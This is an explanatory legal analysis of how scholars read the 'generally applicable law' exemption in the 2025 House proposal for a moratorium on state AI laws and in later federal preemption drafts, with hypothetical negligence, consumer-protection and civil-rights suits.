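# How legal scholars read the "generally applicable law" exemption in proposals for federal AI preemption

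## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the wording of its exemption

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters said ordinary state law, such as negligence or consumer fraud law, would survive because the bill exempted "generally applicable" laws. Critics answered that the text did not guarantee this. The Senate removed the provision that July, so no court chose between the two readings. But members of Congress have continued to propose similar bans, and each raises the question of which state laws would survive.

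### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and courts sort it into three kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it meant to leave the states no room, as the Supreme Court has held for the safety of nuclear power plants. In conflict preemption, a court sets aside an individual state law because nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or because the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do.

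The 2025 proposal, headed "Moratorium", was an express preemption of state law. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (2025), Gabriel Weil, who teaches torts and AI law at Touro Law, called it unprecedented for Congress to displace so much state law without enacting any substantial federal policy on the same concerns. He found only narrower precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act stopped states from taxing internet access, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped them from regulating airline "rates, routes, or services".

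The lack of a federal policy also affects interpretation. A court decides whether field or conflict preemption applies by comparing state law with federal law, and here there was very little federal law to compare. The court would have relied almost entirely on the wording of the ban and its exemption.

Congress often pairs an express ban on state laws with a savings clause, which specifies which state laws survive. The moratorium's savings clause is a "rule of construction", an instruction to courts about how to read the ban. Such a clause only narrows the ban, so a state law it exempts can still be invalid for another reason. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued over a missing airbag. Federal car-safety law preserved liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes most of tort law, and the Supreme Court agreed that this put the suit outside the statute's express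 ban. But the Court held that federal law preempted the suit anyway, because a duty to install airbags would have obstructed a federal regulation that let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court has often presumed that Congress does not displace state law in fields that states have traditionally governed, such as compensation for injury, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". A court that applied this presumption against preemption would read an ambiguous exemption as allowing an injured person's suit.

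A lawyer defending state tort law against the moratorium could have invoked the presumption against preemption, but it is uncertain how much it would have helped. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to apply the presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause and looked to the clause's plain wording instead. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about how far that decision goes. The Third Circuit, for example, has kept applying the presumption to claims over defective products.

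### The text the House passed

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the U.S. Congress' *HR 1*, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The section would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Under subsection (c), for ten years from enactment, no state or local government could have enforced any of its laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce". Because the ban applied only to enforcement, legislatures could still have passed such laws, and existing ones would have stayed on the books.

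Much of the ban's reach came from its definitions. It defined an AI model as a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs, and an AI system as practically any equipment or data system that runs even partly on AI. The definition of an automated decision system was broader still, covering any computation that draws on machine learning, AI, data analytics or "statistical modeling" and whose "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, replaces a human decision or materially influences one. Because any one of those techniques is enough, a credit score that a bank computes with a decades-old statistical formula fits the definition, though few people would call it AI. So does software that ranks rental applicants by analyzing their payment histories.

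The rule of construction, in subsection (c)(2), set out what states could go on enforcing. Outside criminal law, a state law had to meet three conditions to escape the ban:

- Its "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal impediments to AI or facilitate its deployment or operation, or else to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning or procurement in a way that helps people adopt AI.
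- It imposes no substantive requirement on AI, whether of design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation or anything else. There are two exceptions. One covers requirements under federal law. The other covers a requirement under a "generally applicable law", provided that the law imposes it "in the same manner" on non-AI models and systems with comparable functions.
- It imposes no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and cost-based and treats AI like other systems that perform comparable functions.

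The disputed phrase is thus an exception within the second of three conditions. Suppose a state attorney general wants to enforce a deceptive-practices statute against a retailer whose chatbot misstates prices. The statute applies in the same way to a retailer whose ordinary website misstates prices, so it seems to meet the second condition. It charges no fee, so it meets the third. But it was not enacted to help companies deploy AI, so it fails the first. Because the bill joins the conditions with "and", a literal reading would require a law to meet all three. The exemption would then have protected only general laws whose primary purpose was to promote AI, and there are almost none. Weil wrote that neither the text the House passed nor the earlier committee text appeared to support the claim that generally applicable law was exempt. Scholars disagree about whether courts would have read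 the clause so strictly.

The broad definitions also cause trouble in the second condition, which depends on how a law treats models and systems other than AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. The more those three terms cover, the fewer systems remain for comparison. A state that wanted to show its lending law treats AI like everything else could not point to conventional credit scoring, because the bill counted that as an automated decision system too. It might point to human loan officers, but a person is not obviously a "model" or a "system".

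A separate exemption for criminal law had none of these conditions. States could have kept enforcing any provision "to the extent that" violating it "carries a criminal penalty". A prosecutor could therefore have charged someone who used AI to commit fraud, whether or not the ban blocked the victim's civil suit. On its face, the clause would also have let a legislature keep an AI-specific rule enforceable by attaching a criminal penalty to it.

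This carve-out was a late addition that does not appear in the version that came out of committee, the U.S. Congress' earlier *HR 1* (2025). That version also barred the enforcement of any law "regulating" AI, with no mention of "limiting" or "restricting" and no reference to interstate commerce. A comparative print from the U.S. Congress sets the old and new wording side by side and shows a smaller edit that bears on the "and". In the committee text, facilitating AI and streamlining procedures were separate conditions, and a law had to meet both of them along with the rest. The redraft joined these two with "or" but kept the "and" that connects them to the other conditions, including the one about generally applicable law. Because the drafters changed one connective and kept the one next to it, the surviving "and" is harder to read as a slip. They may still have missed it in haste, since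 the House passed the bill on May 22, 2025, nine days after the committee advanced it.

### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

The House had put the moratorium in a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and Weil judged that the moratorium almost certainly lacked them.

The Byrd Rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can include. Every provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to a non-budgetary aim. A provision with no budgetary effect can still qualify if it is a necessary term or condition of a provision that has one. Any senator may object to a provision on these grounds, and if the presiding officer upholds the objection, reversing the ruling takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on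 the chamber's rules, hears arguments from both parties beforehand, and the majority usually removes whatever she finds "extraneous".

Weil argued that the House version failed on both counts. State AI laws might indirectly affect the federal budget, for instance by changing what agencies pay for AI products, but any such effect was incidental to the aim of stopping state regulation. A ten-year nationwide ban was also not plausibly a necessary condition of spending $500 million on the Commerce Department's computer systems.

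Weil cited two rulings from 2021 as precedent. The parliamentarian had advised against including a minimum wage increase, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have substantial effects on the budget. She had also advised against giving legal status to certain undocumented immigrants, reportedly because this was a "tremendous and enduring policy change" that outweighed its budgetary effects. Both measures were much more directly linked to federal money than the moratorium was, and the Democratic majority at the time accepted both rulings. Weil did not expect Republicans to override the parliamentarian either. Their leader, John Thune, had already said that doing so over border security and taxes would be "totally akin to killing the filibuster".

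The argument looks strong, but the parliamentarian never had to rule on it because the Senate changed the text first. According to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), the Senate Commerce Committee released a version on June 5, 2025 that would have made observing the ten-year moratorium a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant program that Congress created in 2021. The bill would have added $500 million to the program.

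Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, explained the redraft as a response to the Byrd Rule. They wrote that the House's blanket ban would probably have violated the rule and that a link to federal spending improved the chances of complying with it. A condition on a grant is part of the terms on which the government spends money, whereas the House ban only appeared alongside an appropriation for something else. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the Senate version on June 21, a ruling the Covington lawyers called a surprise. Her ruling does not refute Weil, whose argument concerned the House text, and the committee's decision to rewrite that text suggests that its members saw the same problem.

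The House version of the moratorium would have bound every state directly. The Senate redraft instead made it a condition of receiving federal money, relying on the Constitution's Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to the money it gives states. In principle, a state could have turned down the money and kept enforcing its AI laws, though lawyers disputed whether Congress could lawfully set such a condition.

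### From the Senate vote to December 2026

MacDonough's ruling allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill, but the moratorium had opponents in both parties. Inside Global Tech named the Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson among them, as well as the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey. In the House, the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but then vowed to oppose the moratorium. An amendment of June 29 reworked the exemption, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. President Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery recorded in *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*.

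By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", whose power to displace state law is in dispute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had still enacted no general preemption of state AI laws, though its members had drafted several versions. One was a bipartisan House draft for a three-year ban on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Another, a Senate draft,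 would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

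## What makes a law "generally applicable"

Supporters and critics of the moratorium agreed that a law that singles out AI is not generally applicable. According to Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, little else about the exemption is certain. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, he writes that California's SB 53 would probably not qualify because it puts duties on AI companies in particular, requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans.

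Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued in a comment for Hendrix's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (2025) that a court would only need to see whether a law singles out AI, without settling what counts as AI. He thought a law that mentions "AI models" or "automated decision systems" clearly singles it out, but allowed that there may be "some edge cases". Bullock expects those cases to take years of litigation, with different courts reaching different answers.

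### Three possible tests

The edge cases arise because a law can single out AI in more than one sense. Its text may name AI, legislators may have passed it because of AI, or it may burden AI more than other technology. For some laws these tests give different results:

| Law | Names AI? | Passed because of AI? | Burdens AI more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | No | Yes | Probably |
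| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | No | No | Arguably |
| Negligence | No | No | Not as a rule |

Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act bans the unauthorized reproduction of an artist's voice by any technological means. It never mentions AI, but Bullock considers it obvious that legislators were responding to AI, which had made far more accurate copies of famous voices possible. The act would count as generally applicable if courts looked only at its words, but probably not if they looked at its origin or its effects.

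The 2008 Illinois act requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprints, voiceprint or face scan, whatever technology it uses. Jake Karr, acting director of New York University's technology law clinic, described it to Hendrix as generally applicable in both "scope and intent", which covers the first two tests. The third test is harder, because an employer with a fingerprint time clock can hand each worker a consent form, while a company that trains facial recognition software on millions of strangers' photographs has no practical way to ask them all.

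Bullock reported that courts have discussed "generally applicable" in preemption cases, but that his institute had found no decision that helps much with AI. The nearest guidance comes from cases on other subjects. The Federal Arbitration Act makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, except on grounds that would defeat any contract. California courts had refused to enforce many consumer contracts that banned class actions, whether they sent disputes to arbitration or to court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law displaced this rule anyway, because it interfered with arbitration in practice. The Court also looked at practical effects in a religious freedom case, *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993). A Florida city had passed ordinances against animal sacrifice that never named the Santería religion but left almost every other way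 of killing animals legal. The Court found the ordinances were not generally applicable.

These cases suggest that a statute would not count as generally applicable merely because it omits the words "artificial intelligence." But they are weak precedents for the moratorium. The first rested on a federal policy favoring arbitration and the second on a constitutional right, and a court might find no equivalent policy or right behind a ban on state AI laws.

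### The "comparable functions" condition

The House text also required a generally applicable law to treat AI like other systems with "comparable functions". This requirement is easy to apply when AI does a job that was previously done another way.

Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, told Hendrix that much of what people value or fear in AI has no older counterpart. His examples were realistic deepfakes, autonomous driving, facial recognition and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants. Suppose Illinois sued a company that identifies strangers by matching their faces against billions of photographs, and no system without AI could do this. The exemption's wording could support a ruling against the state, because no comparable system faces the same requirement, or a ruling for the state, because the law treats all comparable systems alike and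 there are none.

The outcome would also depend on how broadly the court described the function. A fingerprint reader is comparable if the function is "identifying people", but nothing is comparable if the function is "naming a stranger from a snapshot".

The bill's definitions narrow the comparison further. Brody (2025) is a civil rights lawyer affiliated with the Multiracial Democracy Project at George Washington University Law School. He argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that the definition of an automated decision system covers "any meaningful use of a computer". If so, a comparable system would have to work without a computer, and a law against landlords using software to raise rents unfairly might be preempted. His reading depends heavily on the phrase "data analytics", which the bill doesn't define. A court could read the phrase more narrowly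 and exclude, say, a program that applies fixed tax rates.

In *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), Hung, an assistant professor of law at City University of Hong Kong, saw a different problem, the section's "statutory silence on definitions", and analyzed the section's use of the terms "covered entity" and "supersede". The text the House passed contains neither term, and subsection (d) defines AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Hung's account of the wording is therefore not reliable.

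Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, supported the moratorium and expected the condition to cause much less trouble. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), they predicted that technology-neutral laws would survive. For example, California's consumer privacy law applies to businesses based on their revenue and how much data they handle, so the state could keep enforcing it against AI companies. If California amended the law so that only companies using AI had to assess its impact, the amendment might be preempted, but the rest of the law would remain enforceable.

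Their advice to legislators shows how easy it is to misjudge which laws are generally applicable. They suggested that, rather than ban "AI-driven discrimination in loan applications", a state might strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things that the moratorium stopped states from regulating, so on Chilson's test it would clearly cover such a law. Thierer himself had told Hendrix that the moratorium would "rightly limit" new state rules on automated decision-making, which he called "backdoor AI regulation".

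### Whether "and" defeats the exemption

Brody's more serious objection rests on reading the "and" that joins the exemption's three conditions literally. He thought it practically impossible for a law to meet the first two together. Contract law fails the first because its purpose is not to promote AI. He argued that most laws that do promote technology in a particular industry fail the second because they give that technology special treatment. "Practically impossible" is slightly too strong, since a state law that merely abolished a permit for AI systems would meet all three conditions, though ordinary civil law would not.

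Other lawyers read the conditions as alternatives. Covington's lawyers, summarizing the committee text on Inside Global Tech, put an "or" where the bill has "and". Frazier and Thierer likewise listed each condition as a separate exception. Neither summary gives a reason for the change, and Brody showed why replacing "and" with "or" does not work. A law that charged no fee would escape the ban through the third condition alone, so SB 53 and almost every other law the moratorium was meant to stop would survive.

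Brody did not consider a third structure, in which a law could qualify by meeting either the first or the second condition, as long as it also met the third, on fees. That would protect contract law and still block SB 53, and it is probably what the drafters wanted. The Senate later rearranged the paragraphs in roughly this way. But for a court interpreting the House text, the change would have been ambiguous evidence, since it also suggests that the original wording did not achieve this.

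Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, doubted that a court would fix the clause. He told Hendrix about a hearing where a member of Congress insisted that the moratorium spared consumer protection law and told critics to read the bill. Venzke replied that judges would follow the bill's plain meaning over its supporters' comments. He also thought the "and" might be deliberate, since the House had kept it in its redraft.

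Frazier and Thierer made an argument that does not depend on the "and". A law needs the exemption only if the ban covers it, and the ban covers laws "regulating" AI. The bill does not define that word, and legal writers have long disagreed about its meaning. Frazier and Thierer wrote that if a court found the word ambiguous, the presumption against preemption might lead it to read the ban narrowly, as covering only laws that have AI as their direct subject. A negligence suit over a faulty product would then fall outside the ban and would not need the exemption. They acknowledged the dispute over using the presumption in express preemption cases.

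Brody and Venzke both thought the plain meaning of "regulating" was too broad to cover only laws that single out AI. Venzke compared it to a speed limit, which regulates cars, trucks and scooters without singling out any of them. The full phrase, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", ends in a catchall, which makes a narrow reading even harder to support.

Courts also try to avoid any reading that leaves part of a statute without effect, which creates difficulties for both sides. If the ban covers only laws aimed at AI, as Frazier and Thierer suggested, Congress had no need to exempt generally applicable laws. If Brody is right, the exemption protects hardly any of those laws. The second problem is more serious, because it is much stranger to write an exemption that protects almost none of the laws it names than to clarify that a ban does not reach something it would not have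 reached anyway. Legislators often include such clarifications, and a "rule of construction" is a natural place for them.

The rule has limits. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), the Supreme Court applied a bankruptcy statute as written even though an apparent drafting error had made it ungrammatical and left some of its words with no function. The Court said it was up to Congress to fix such mistakes. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), it considered a sentencing law with three conditions joined by "and", and held that a defendant must meet every one, partly because the alternative would have made one of them pointless. Brody therefore has the better reading of the "and", but his further claim that a near-total block on civil law involving computers is "the only reasonable interpretation" is weaker. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a chemical weapons statute seemed to cover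 a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover. The Court refused to apply it to her because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over ordinary local crime. A judge reluctant to suspend most state civil law for ten years could have reasoned the same way about the word "regulating".

### The amendment of June 29, 2025

The Senate's last version of the moratorium replaced some of these problems with new ones. On June 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had opposed the moratorium partly because of her state's ELVIS Act, announced a compromise with Ted Cruz, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have cut the ban from ten years to five and let states protect artists' voices and children's safety online if their laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Insurance Journal, 2025). In a statement carried by PYMNTS, Blackburn said the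 change would exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

The amended exemption's examples of generally applicable law included the common law and laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. By listing voice and likeness, the drafters implied that a law can be generally applicable even if legislators passed it because of AI. But they also made the third test, the burden on AI, a separate condition in the bill.

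Mackenzie Arnold and Bullock, colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, argued that same evening in *The AI Moratorium* (2025) that this condition would probably undo the protection Blackburn had negotiated. The ELVIS Act, they wrote, applies almost exclusively to AI systems and their output, and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effects, so its burden on AI is likely to be disproportionate. They thought some facial recognition and data protection laws, including laws like the Illinois act, could also lose their exemption under the condition.

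This argument assumes that the burden condition applies to every example on the list, not only to the last, the common law. Arnold and Bullock gave two reasons for this reading. A comma separates the condition from the whole list, and the common law is general by nature, so there would be little reason to worry that it might burden AI unfairly. The Supreme Court gave weight to a similar comma in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about automated phone calls.

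Their reading of "disproportionate" as a heavier burden than other technologies bear is more open to question. The amendment then referred to what a law needs to "reasonably effectuate" its "broader underlying purposes", which suggests comparing the burden with the law's aim. On that view, a law against voice cloning may burden cloning software heavily as long as it goes no further than needed to protect voices. In support of this reading, a court could also have noted that Congress would hardly name a kind of law in an exemption only to exclude it a few words later. Arnold and Bullock conceded that other readings were possible. They were most confident that companies would go to court over the new wording.

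The R Street Institute, Thierer's employer, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which treats the new examples as simply clarifying an exemption that already covered such laws. But the privacy group EPIC (2025) agreed with Arnold and Bullock that states arguably could not enforce laws like the ELVIS Act.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to show that the law they relied on was not an undue burden. She may be right, because a party who relies on an exception to a statute often has to prove that the exception applies, but a defendant who claims preemption normally has to prove it. The compromise collapsed before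 anyone had to decide who would bear the burden of proof. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn herself led the effort to strike the moratorium from the bill.

### The drafts of 2026

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, dropped most of the disputed language. Section 121 would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The phrase "specifically targeting" appears only in the section's findings, which state its purpose.

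The word "specifically" largely settles the argument over "regulating" in favor of the narrow reading Frazier and Thierer hoped for. The exemptions are also simpler. One preserves any state law "of general applicability" and any state common-law remedy. Another preserves laws that apply to what happens after a developer makes a model available, including its distribution and use. A law has to fit only one exemption, and there is no condition about comparable functions or disproportionate burdens.

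Under this wording, the ELVIS Act would probably survive even if it is not generally applicable, because it mainly governs how people use and distribute voice-cloning tools. SB 53 would not survive. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office also said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* likewise concluded that the three frontier laws were at risk, but that many other state laws, such as rules for companion chatbots, were not.

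American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that most of the uncertainty is now about where developing a model ends and deploying it begins. The draft defines development to include deciding, before release, whether a model is safe enough to deploy. If a state banned the release of untested models, a developer would say that the law regulates this decision, while the state would say that it regulates the release. Modified models complicate the distinction because anyone who fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for a new purpose) counts as the developer of the result. A hospital that fine-tunes a released model would be engaged in development again.

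Bullock's original question also remains open, since the draft does not define "general applicability". A state law could require a permit for any computing job above a size that few besides AI developers ever reach, without mentioning AI. A court would still have to decide whether to judge the law by its words, its origin or its effects.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on September 11 that they were divided over how far the bill should go and that Cantwell had publicly raised concerns. Three days later, Stan wrote that the negotiators had still not published a text. Without one, nobody outside the talks could know whether the bill would exempt generally applicable laws, or on what conditions. The negotiators also planned to require AI developers to design their products with the aim of preventing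 catastrophic risks. A state law could then be preempted for conflicting with that federal requirement, even if an exemption covered it.

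## Lawsuits for injury, consumer protection and civil rights under the exemption

People harmed by an AI system can rarely sue under a statute written for AI, so most lawsuits rely on older law, such as negligence, a state's ban on deceptive business practices or a civil rights act. The exemption mattered a great deal to such lawsuits under the text the House passed, as one dispute from each area shows.

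### Is judge-made law a "law or regulation"?

The proposed moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing any "law or regulation" that regulates AI. That phrase plainly covers statutes, but negligence is common law, and the Supreme Court has reached different results on whether a federal ban on state rules covers common-law claims.

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued the maker of a motorboat engine for selling it without a propeller guard, after his wife fell from the boat and the propeller struck and killed her. The Federal Boat Safety Act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set its own safety standard for boats, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that this phrase did not cover his suit. It reasoned that "a law" suggests a discrete enactment, which the common law is not, and that if "law" were broad enough to include judge-made rules, it would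 also include regulations, so Congress would not have needed to mention them. The act's savings clause, which preserved liability at common law, supported this reading.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a suit over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, and federal law barred states from imposing "any requirement" on a medical device that differed from federal requirements. The Court reasoned that a tort duty counts as a requirement because a jury that awards damages is in effect demanding a safer design than the one the FDA approved.

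Legal scholars appear not to have applied either case to the moratorium in print, but a congressman cited *Riegel* after the Senate had removed the moratorium. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) transcribes a subcommittee hearing on September 18, 2025. Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued there that a statute preempting state AI laws also preempts common law unless it provides otherwise. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, assumed the reverse. He asked Kevin Frazier whether common law remains available to the states unless Congress expressly overrides it, and Frazier agreed, "absent very clear language".

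Both positions are too simple. Johnson's rule comes from a statute about "requirements", a word the moratorium used in its exemption but not in its ban. Frazier's rule is hard to reconcile with *Riegel*, where the Court held that a statute preempted common-law claims even though it did not mention them.

*Sprietsma* is the closer precedent, since the moratorium paired "law" with "regulation" as the boat act did. A court could still distinguish it because the moratorium covered "any" law rather than "a" law and had no clause preserving common-law liability. In *Northwest v. Ginsberg* (2014), the Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act displaced common-law claims, but that act's list also includes "other provision having the force and effect of law."

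### A missed tumor

Suppose a hospital uses an AI program to read chest scans. The program labels an early tumor harmless, the radiologist accepts the result, and the cancer spreads before anyone catches the mistake. The patient sues the developer for testing the program on too few people, and the hospital for letting its radiologist rely on it. (If the FDA had given the program the full approval that the catheter in *Riegel* had, the claim against the developer might fail even without a moratorium. Most AI diagnostic software goes through a quicker review that usually leaves such claims intact.)

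The exemption lists "civil liability" among the things a state law must not impose on AI, so the patient would have to rely on the exception for generally applicable law to bring this suit.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned memorandum on the committee's website, concludes that the exemption saves nothing and that the moratorium would block any suit over an AI misdiagnosis. The American Association for Justice probably wrote it, because the committee's press release *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* credits that group with one of the memorandum's paragraphs, word for word. The association was formerly called the Association of Trial Lawyers of America, and its members make their living from such suits. Its chief executive, Linda Lipsen, also opposed the moratorium in *The House version of the "big, beautiful bill"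 would block consumer protections*.

The memorandum, which analyzes the committee text, argues mainly that the "comparable functions" condition is impossible to meet because AI will usually replace a person rather than another technology. That is a difficulty for the patient, though a court might accept a chemical blood test as comparable because it also detects disease. The memorandum also asserts, without citing a case, that the Supreme Court has made clear that "regulating" includes common law. The Court did observe in *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) that an award of damages can regulate conduct as effectively as an order. This helps the developer show that negligence law "regulates" AI, but not that negligence is a "law or regulation".

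If the court read the ban broadly, it would dismiss the claim against the developer. A verdict that the company should have tested more would impose a performance requirement on an AI system, and negligence law would not qualify for the exemption because its purpose is not to promote AI. The patient could not wait ten years to sue, because most states allow only a few years to file a malpractice suit and the bill did not pause those deadlines.

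On a narrow reading, the patient has three arguments for letting the suit proceed. The court could follow *Sprietsma* and hold that the ban does not cover common law. It could hold that a law "regulates" AI only if it is aimed at AI. Or it could read the exemption generously and find a comparable system. The patient needs only one of these arguments to succeed, so the suit would probably have survived. The claim against the hospital is stronger because it concerns a doctor's duty to check a result before acting on it, whatever produced the result.

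Not all opponents of the moratorium shared the trial lawyers' view that its earlier text affected common-law claims. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists dozens of laws at risk, nearly all of which address AI or automated decisions, and does not mention negligence or malpractice. The AFL-CIO, the main U.S. labor federation, called the June 29 amendment "dangerously worse" than the earlier text because companies could now use its burden condition against common-law claims, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. That comparison makes sense only if the earlier text had left common law alone.

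### A chatbot advertised as safe for children

Consumer protection law is the main tool state attorneys general have against dishonest companies. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, helped lead 40 attorneys general in opposing the moratorium. In a May 16, 2025 press release, he warned that Americans would suffer "repeated violations of their privacy, consumer protection, and antitrust laws" (Tennessee Attorney General 2025). At a press conference the next month, he predicted ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress*.

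That August, Skrmetti led a coalition of 44 attorneys general in warning AI companies about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*, 2025). In a hypothetical later case, he sues a company that advertised its chatbot as safe for children although its own tests showed otherwise. He seeks penalties and an order to stop the advertisements under Tennessee's consumer protection act, which bans deceptive practices in every kind of business.

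On a narrow reading he wins easily, because the act regulates what companies tell their customers and would apply in the same way to a toy maker. Several writers expected courts to take this view. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI*, a law firm's commentary on the committee text, found no apparent intention to affect neutral laws. Frazier wrote in The National Law Review that states could still enforce general consumer protection laws. Even NetChoice, a technology trade group, accepted when it opposed a Tennessee chatbot bill in 2026 that the White House's preemption proposals would spare consumer fraud statutes. It argued, however, that they would not spare the bill's requirements that chatbot companies write child safety plans and report incidents.

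The company's best precedent would be *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). State attorneys general tried to use general deceptive-practices laws against misleading airfare advertisements. The Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act preempted this use of the laws, and called an exception for general laws an "utterly irrational loophole". But the airline act covered any state law "relating to" airline rates, a much broader phrase than "regulating", and it had no exemption for general laws, while the moratorium did. If a court decided that the "and" in the moratorium's exemption defeated the exemption, the company could cite *Morales* to argue that the generality of Tennessee's act made no difference.

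The result could also depend on what Skrmetti asked for. An order to withdraw a false advertisement would not change the chatbot. But Tennessee's act also bans unfair practices, and he might argue that it was unfair to offer this chatbot to children at all. In response, a court might order age checks or stronger content filters, which are requirements on the design of an AI system. He would then need the exemption, which would require him to find a comparable product without AI. The deception claim would probably survive, but the outcome of the unfairness claim is uncertain.

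### A biased hiring program

Suppose an Illinois warehouse company ranks job applicants with software that gives lower scores to people from ZIP codes where most residents are Black. A rejected applicant sues under the Illinois Human Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in hiring, whatever the means. She can't rely on *Sprietsma* because the Act is a statute.

If the ban covers only laws aimed at AI, she can proceed. The intuition behind this reading is that a candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm from a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm, as Boston College law professor Daniel Lyons writes in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025). On a broad reading, the ban also reaches her suit, because the ranking software is an automated decision system and a ruling against the company would restrict how it uses that software.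 The obvious comparison is with a human recruiter, who probably doesn't count as a comparable system, so her case is weaker than the patient's.

She could still sue under federal law, which the moratorium did not affect. But the main federal employment discrimination statute applies only to employers with at least 15 workers, while the Illinois act covers employers with even one.

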